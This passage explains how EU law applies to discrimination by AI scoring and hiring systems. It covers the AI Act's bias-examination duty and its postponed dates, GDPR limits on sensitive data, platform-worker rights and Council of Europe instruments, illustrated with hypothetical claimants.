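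Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching these prohibitions. People affected can complain to the supervisory authority, but the AI Act does not give them a claim for compensation. The GDPR does, if they can show that a breach of the GDPR caused them damage.

### The duty to examine training data for bias

Most of the AI Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring, and life and health insurance. The agency that scored Pieter would therefore be covered. Car insurance is not on the list, so these duties don't apply to a car insurer that charges more when an address contains a letter.

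Article 10 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine its training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to "discrimination prohibited under Union law". The developer must also take measures against any such biases it finds.

The last phrase brings in the limits of the equality directives. Pieter's browser is not a protected ground, so a bias against its users does not lead to prohibited discrimination. Combined grounds are less clear. If recruitment software rejected most women of Moroccan origin but showed only small gaps by sex or ethnic origin alone, its developer could cite *Parris* and argue that EU law does not prohibit this pattern, so there is no duty to look for it. The developer of software that sets wages could not argue this, because the Pay Transparency Directive expressly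 covers sex combined with ethnic origin. Developers might therefore check a company's wage software for this combination but not its recruitment software.

The words "negative impact on fundamental rights" may close part of this gap. The Charter's ban on discrimination protects one of those rights, and its list of grounds is open, so a careful developer should look at combined grounds and probably at poverty too. The Charter can apply because the developer's work falls under EU law, unlike the dismissal in *Kaltoft*. It is doubtful that this wording covers users of a particular browser, since a court would first have to see their lower scores as an interference with a fundamental right.

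Article 10 requires an examination and suitable measures, but a developer who complies may still produce a model that disadvantages someone. If the developer skipped the examination, Samira could use that as evidence, alongside her figures on applicants.

### Sensitive data and combinations

Testing for bias against people with a particular combination of protected characteristics requires data on those characteristics, and Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the use of most of it. The article covers data on ethnic origin, religion or belief, health and sexual orientation, among other things, but not sex or age. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six grounds in the equality directives, only the pair of sex and age involves no data covered by Article 9.

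To check for intersectional discrimination, a company needs data on both grounds for the same people, not just separate totals for each ground. If it knows only that 50 of its 100 rejected applicants are women and 50 are of Moroccan origin, the number of women of Moroccan origin could be anything from 0 to 50.

The AI Act originally allowed only developers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and only exceptionally. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it. Since 27 July 2026 it has also covered the companies and authorities that use high-risk systems, as well as developers and users of other AI. The processing must be strictly necessary, and six conditions apply:

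- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent re-use, and the data are secure and, for instance, pseudonymised.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.
- Its records state why the processing was necessary.

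Some of these conditions could hinder testing. A supervisor might ask why the company did not request anonymous figures from a statistics office, as the auditors of the Dutch student grants did. The ban on access by other parties could exclude an outside auditor, depending on how courts interpret it. Once the company has deleted the data, a claimant may find only the test results, if the company kept them.

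The permission does not oblige applicants to disclose their religion or origin, so the data may cover only those who volunteer this information. It also does not oblige the transport company to test anything. The new article states that it creates no such duty for users of high-risk systems, or for developers and users of other AI.

Finding Pieter's group doesn't require sensitive data, because the agency already records browsers and phones. A clustering program like the one used on the student grants, or a decision tree trained on the refusals, could search those records. But the agency has no clear legal duty to run the search.

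### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus left the bans on social scoring and exploitation unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were not ready.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on social scoring and exploitation | 2 February 2025 |
| Wider permission to use sensitive data against bias | 27 July 2026 |
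| Duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits (originally August 2026) | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

The second-last date is why European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

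Private companies can keep older systems out of the rules for longer. If the agency first puts its scoring model into service before 2 December 2027, the duties will apply only once it significantly changes the design. The preamble extends this to further copies of the same type and model. It does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a design change. If retraining does not count, a model could create new groups every year without ever falling under Article 10.

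From December 2027, banks will also have to assess a credit-scoring system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Smuha's note, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, lists creditworthiness and insurance pricing among the uses that require this assessment. A bank must identify the groups likely to be affected, whether or not the law protects them, but it can hardly identify a group that it doesn't know the model has created.

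Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, even if a human made the final decision. This would help Pieter if an employee had signed the refusal. The article formally applied from August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that he must wait until then for an explanation.

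Equality bodies now have a clearer right to obtain documents about AI systems through the supervisory authority, but they may use it only where their mandate requires it. The Dutch equality body could request documents about Samira's software, but probably not about Pieter's browser. Often the documents will not exist before the end of 2027.

The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed making it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception in Article 22. The Parliament and the Council were still negotiating in August 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). If they adopt this part of the proposal, Pieter's bank could more easily justify a fully automated refusal, though he could still contest it.

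### Platform workers

People who work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, have stronger rights on paper under the Platform Work Directive (2024/2831), which Member States had until 2 December 2026 to transpose. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed workers as well as employees and do not depend on a protected ground.

A platform must tell workers which automated systems it uses, which data each system considers and how much weight it gives the main factors. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, and the platform must give the worker written reasons. She can ask for a review, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision breached her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her.

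The delivery driver in Germany whose app failed to recognise his face and locked him out could rely on these rules without proving that the software works less well for Black people. A courier who got fewer orders because of her phone model could also demand an explanation. Pieter has no comparable right to written reasons from every lender that refuses him.

Platforms must evaluate at least every two years how their systems affect workers, including equal treatment, and change or stop any system that carries a high risk of discrimination. The directive also bars them from processing personal data to infer a worker's ethnic origin, migration status, religion, disability or sexual orientation. A platform therefore could not infer origin from surnames, as the accountants who examined the Dutch student grants did. To test whether its system disadvantages women of Moroccan origin, it would have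 to ask workers about their origin, under the conditions of Article 4a.

### The Council of Europe's work on equality and AI

The Council of Europe has prepared a treaty and a recommendation on AI. The treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, requires states to respect equality and the ban on discrimination as existing law defines them, so it adds no protected grounds. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (June 2025) set out the EU's plan to conclude the treaty. A new committee on digital technologies has been responsible for the treaty since January 2026, according to CADE's *Council of Europe establishes new steering committee on emerging digital technologies*.

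The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 on equality and artificial intelligence* (2026), adopted by its Committee of Ministers in March, is more specific but not binding. It has an open list of characteristics, including property, social origin and migrant status, and asks states to pay particular attention to intersectional discrimination. It covers discrimination by proxy only where there is a link with a protected characteristic, which Pieter lacks. However, it encourages states to research new forms of discrimination arising from AI and use the findings in legislative reform. The Council of Europe's *Equality and Artificial Intelligence* page offers guidelines for equality bodies and reports continuing work on examples and tools for putting the recommendation into practice.

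The recommendation's most useful proposals for claimants concern proof. It asks states to consider letting equality bodies test AI systems as well as read the documents about them, and to consider allowing collective claims. It also asks them to apply or consider rules that shift the burden of proof, especially where a company allegedly took no measures against bias or failed to disclose information it owed. Under such a rule, Samira would not need complete figures if the transport company refused to explain its software. Pieter would benefit only if his country also required companies to justify an unexplained difference between browsers.
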